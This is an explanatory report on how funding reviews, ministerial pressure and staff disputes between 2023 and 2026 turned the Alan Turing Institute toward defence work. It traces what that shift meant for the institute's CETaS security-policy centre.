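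EPSRC was to withhold further core funding until the institute had met the conditions or agreed a timetable for meeting them. The panel had shared draft recommendations with the chief executive and chair in September 2023, and the Turing changed its governing documents on 8 February 2024, more than two months before the review was published. EPSRC awarded the new grant in May 2024. The panel also blamed EPSRC for some of the institute's difficulties. EPSRC had been paying core funding one year at a time, which made long projects risky, and the panel recommended at least £15 million a year for five years.

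The review panel named CETaS as an example of work that added to what universities were already doing, because it brought policymakers together with researchers from many disciplines. This endorsement mattered because the panel wanted the Turing to concentrate on research that a single university could not easily do.

The panel also wanted the Turing to keep a clear register of interests and to define its role towards government, including whether it gave advice or carried out commissions. CETaS does both, often for the same agencies. The panel found that the institute had no single process for checking the quality of its advice, and it warned of a possible tension between defence partnerships and responsible innovation.

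EPSRC's panel thought that the Turing would need significant funds from elsewhere to advise government on a large scale. This is consistent with CETaS relying mainly on defence income, although the panel was writing about the institute as a whole.

### Turing 2.0 and the cuts

In March 2023, the Turing published a new strategy to organise its research around defence and national security, environment and sustainability, and health. During 2024–25, it reviewed more than 100 projects and closed, spun out or completed 78 that did not fit the strategy. Its chief scientist, Mark Girolami, gave a slightly different count in April 2025, saying that 22 of 104 projects would continue.

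The institute then extended the restructuring to its support teams. The restructuring put dozens of jobs at risk, and 93 employees signed a letter at the end of 2024 expressing no confidence in the leadership. Jean Innes, the chief executive, wrote in the annual report that the closures did not reflect on the quality of the work.

The Alan Turing Institute also made cuts for financial reasons. The group ran deficits of £8.8 million in 2023–24 and £9.2 million in 2024–25, which it covered from reserves. The institute attributed the second deficit to starting new projects while it was still reviewing old ones, and it expected the restructuring to return the charity to surplus.

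Most of these decisions came before ministers publicly asked for a turn to defence. Girolami had announced the reduction in research programmes three months before the minister's letter of July 2025, although UnHerd (2025) described the letter as an instruction to close most of them. Turing 2.0 kept health and the environment alongside defence.

### Peter Kyle's letter

In July 2025, Peter Kyle, then science and technology secretary, wrote to the Turing's chair, Doug Gurr. He wanted the institute to prioritise "defence, national security and sovereign capabilities" and to have a new leadership team that reflected this (Villegas, 2025, *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence*). Kyle also wrote that the institute's non-defence work "would need to be reoriented" to support the new focus, according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security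 following Peter Kyle intervention*.

Kyle wrote that the Turing should continue to receive the funding it needed to carry out its reforms, but that the government might review its longer-term funding the following year. The BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* reported that further investment would depend on the institute delivering his vision. By August the BBC was describing this in stronger terms, as a threat to withdraw funding.

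Kyle acknowledged in the letter that the Turing was independent, and in November Baroness Lloyd told the House of Lords that he had been "proposing" changes, as Parallel Parliament records. The trustees would have found the proposal hard to refuse because the core grant made up more than a third of the group's income, and in March 2025 the charity had £11.1 million in free reserves, enough for about seven months of operating costs by the trustees' measure.

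The government had its own reasons for wanting more defence research. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had just committed Britain to NATO's target of spending 5% of national income on defence and security by 2035, of which up to 1.5% could go on wider security. When the BBC asked whether funding for the Turing would count towards the target, Downing Street did not answer directly but said the 1.5% would include investments in the country's resilience. If the grant qualified, a Turing focused on defence would help ministers reach the target without extra spending.

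### The staff complaint and the Turing's reply

In August 2025, a group of employees complained anonymously to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. The BBC's *Staff fear UK's Turing AI Institute at risk of collapse* reports that they accused the leadership of misusing public money, creating a "toxic internal culture" and failing to deliver the charity's mission. They also warned that losing the core grant could cause the institute to collapse. That fear was reasonable given the level of its reserves, although Kyle had not proposed to stop the money immediately.

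Innes and Gurr published their reply to Kyle on 15 August. They agreed to "step up" the institute's work on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities, and to build closer relationships with those communities "at executive and board level", according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). The Stack reported that the institute had already set up a senior working group of its own staff and government officials. But Gurr told employees that defence should not be the "sole focus". The BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus* reported that work on health and the environment would continue where it served the aims of the government and private funders. The complainants called the response "performative".

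UKRI had passed an earlier whistleblowing complaint to the Turing's own whistleblowing team. Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* reported that UKRI did not investigate directly, on the grounds that the institute was an independent legal entity. The institute said an independent investigation of that complaint had found no concerns. In October, Gurr told the BBC that a third party had examined all the staff's allegations and found "no substance" in them, but he did not name the investigator. The BBC's *Turing AI Institute boss denies accusations of 'toxic internal culture'* said the Charity Commission was still investigating the institute. In 2026 the commission gave the trustees advice, one of the mildest steps it can take.

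UKRI's position is hard to reconcile with ministers' behaviour. The government left a complaint with the Turing because the institute was independent, yet involved itself in the institute's research strategy. UKRI had other ways to check on the institute, and its auditors had examined governance and funding as part of the 2023 review.

Innes resigned on 27 August and announced it on 4 September. Kyle moved to the business department in the September reshuffle, and Liz Kendall replaced him. One employee told Times Higher Education that the resignation would not be enough, because other senior figures had been in post since before Innes arrived (*UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*, 2025).

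Horton (2025) reported in *New Turing Programme Aims to Harness AI for National Priorities* that the Turing had announced its new programme in late October. The programme's main addition in security was a mission to defend critical national infrastructure, such as energy and transport, against cyber attacks. The institute listed CETaS, the Defence Artificial Intelligence Research centre and the AI for Cyber Defence Research Centre as its existing work in the field. The board had asked Blythe Crawford, a former Royal Air Force commodore, how the institute could best support the government's plans for AI in defence and intelligence. Crawford was due to make recommendations in November, after the institute had chosen its new mission.

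### Arguments over the turn to defence

Gurr argued for the change on the grounds that the world had become more dangerous, that data and technology would matter more in any conflict, and that the Turing had long experience of security work. Louis Mosley, head of the British arm of the software company Palantir, welcomed it and said that Britain was in an AI arms race. Palantir supplies the armed forces, so Mosley had a commercial interest in military AI. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, wanted a more drastic change and called for the institute to be "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up", according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* (2025).

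Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chaired the parliamentary group on AI, objected to using defence research as "cover for broader institutional failure", though not to defence research itself. He called a nearly exclusive focus on defence a perversion of the Turing's original mission, and thought the country needed a body that could give dispassionate advice on the ethics and regulation of AI. DSIT replied that the institute relied heavily on public money, so it was fair for the government to have "some kind of input". It did not say who would give the advice Clement-Jones wanted.

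His concern is directly relevant to CETaS, which gives independent policy advice, though only on security. Helen Margetts and Cosmina Dorobantu, who ran a Turing programme that helped the public sector use AI, had left in July 2025. After Innes resigned, senior leaders reportedly told staff at a meeting that digital society and policy did not interest ministers. If Times Higher Education's account of the meeting is right, CETaS was doing policy work, which had gone out of favour, but in security, the field ministers cared about most.

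An employee argued that a single focus was too narrow for a technology with so many uses. The Turing replied in 2025 that health and environmental research would continue. That reply became less convincing in April 2026, when UKRI recommended a single mission.

The Turing's defence work also risked duplication, since the MOD and commercial companies were already developing AI for defence. Gurr accepted that the Turing's role was "not exclusive" and said that the institute was responding to a request at a time of need. Duplication is a stronger objection to the Turing's technical defence research than to CETaS, because the MOD and the agencies cannot easily produce independent policy studies.

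### The midterm review of 2026

UKRI published its assessment of the Turing at the start of April 2026. UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute deemed ‘unsatisfactory’ in review* (2026) led with the verdict that value for money and strategic alignment were "not yet satisfactory". The reviewers also found strong foundations and clear scientific excellence. According to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, they made five main recommendations:

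- a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core"
- stronger governance and a more open way of setting priorities
- the return of external scientific advice and scrutiny
- closer engagement with key stakeholders, including representation on the board
- a framework for measuring value for money, agreed with EPSRC.

The terms of the core grant already provided for a review at about this point, so Kyle's warning about funding does not explain why the review took place, though it may have influenced what the reviewers looked for. In 2024 the funder's panel had supported a strategy with three themes and asked the Turing to carry it out properly. The institute closed dozens of projects to fit those themes, but two years later the funder wanted a single mission, close to the one Kyle had asked for.

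UKRI gave the institute until September 2026 to develop a plan and measures of success with its incoming chief executive, and promised an independent assessment of both. The new chief executive, George Williamson, came from a government security engineering body. He suited the new mission and had direct experience of the agencies the Turing worked for.

On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026) reported that a review had found "positive progress" in giving taxpayers better value. The article called it a midterm review, though the timing also fits the independent assessment UKRI had promised. The finding was modest but a clear improvement on April, and some critics had been calling for the institute to close.

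By then the politicians who had started the turn to defence had left their posts. Andy Burnham led the government (Research Agenda, *UKRI, transformed*, 2026), and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade was publishing the government's work on research computing (Salmon, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, 2026). The turn to defence continued, probably because UKRI had already included it in its recommendations and the institute had appointed a chief executive to carry it out.

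In its exhibitor entry for London Tech Week, the Turing now says that it builds "sovereign AI capability to strengthen national resilience", and lists defence, national security, critical infrastructure, environment and sustainability as its focus. The list does not include health, one of the three themes of Turing 2.0.

### What changed for CETaS

In January 2026, three months after the new programme began, CETaS published a briefing paper, *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026), on what was holding back the market for AI assurance, the business of checking that AI systems work as they should. The paper, written with a centre at Imperial College London that studies the performance of economic sectors, argued that assurance could speed up the adoption of AI and help the economy grow. The centre's forecast for 2026 and its November roadmap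 on AI sovereignty show that it stayed active through the year.

CETaS had always worked on national security, so its remit did not formally narrow. But its recent subjects are close to the government's economic and industrial aims as well as to the concerns of the intelligence agencies. This may reflect the Turing's new priorities, though dependence on foreign AI had also become a pressing security problem, and CETaS researchers could well have chosen the same subjects without pressure from ministers.

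It is unclear whether the job cuts reached CETaS, because the Turing has not published losses by centre. CETaS was recruiting by the summer of 2026, for the one-year research associate post. That October the institute advertised a permanent post, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, at £96,000 to £115,000 a year. The two jobs differ greatly in seniority, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the institute making longer commitments to building AI than to studying policy.

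The documented leadership changes were at levels above CETaS, which now reports through the defence directorate to a chief executive with a background in government security. There is no public evidence that ministers or the institute removed anyone from CETaS or told its researchers what to conclude.

The turn to defence probably protected CETaS, because the centre belonged to the one theme that the 2024 panel, Kyle and the 2026 reviewers all supported. Policy researchers in other parts of the Turing lacked that support. The change probably also made the centre more dependent on the agencies it studies. A critical report on GCHQ could offend partners on whom much of a security-focused institute relies, whereas in an institute with many large programmes it would put only part of the work at risk.

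UKRI's recommendations could make CETaS more or less independent of its clients. External scientific scrutiny would give its reports a check that does not depend on those clients. Stakeholders on the board could reduce CETaS's independence if they came from defence and intelligence bodies, which until now have had no right to a seat. UKRI did not say which stakeholders it meant.
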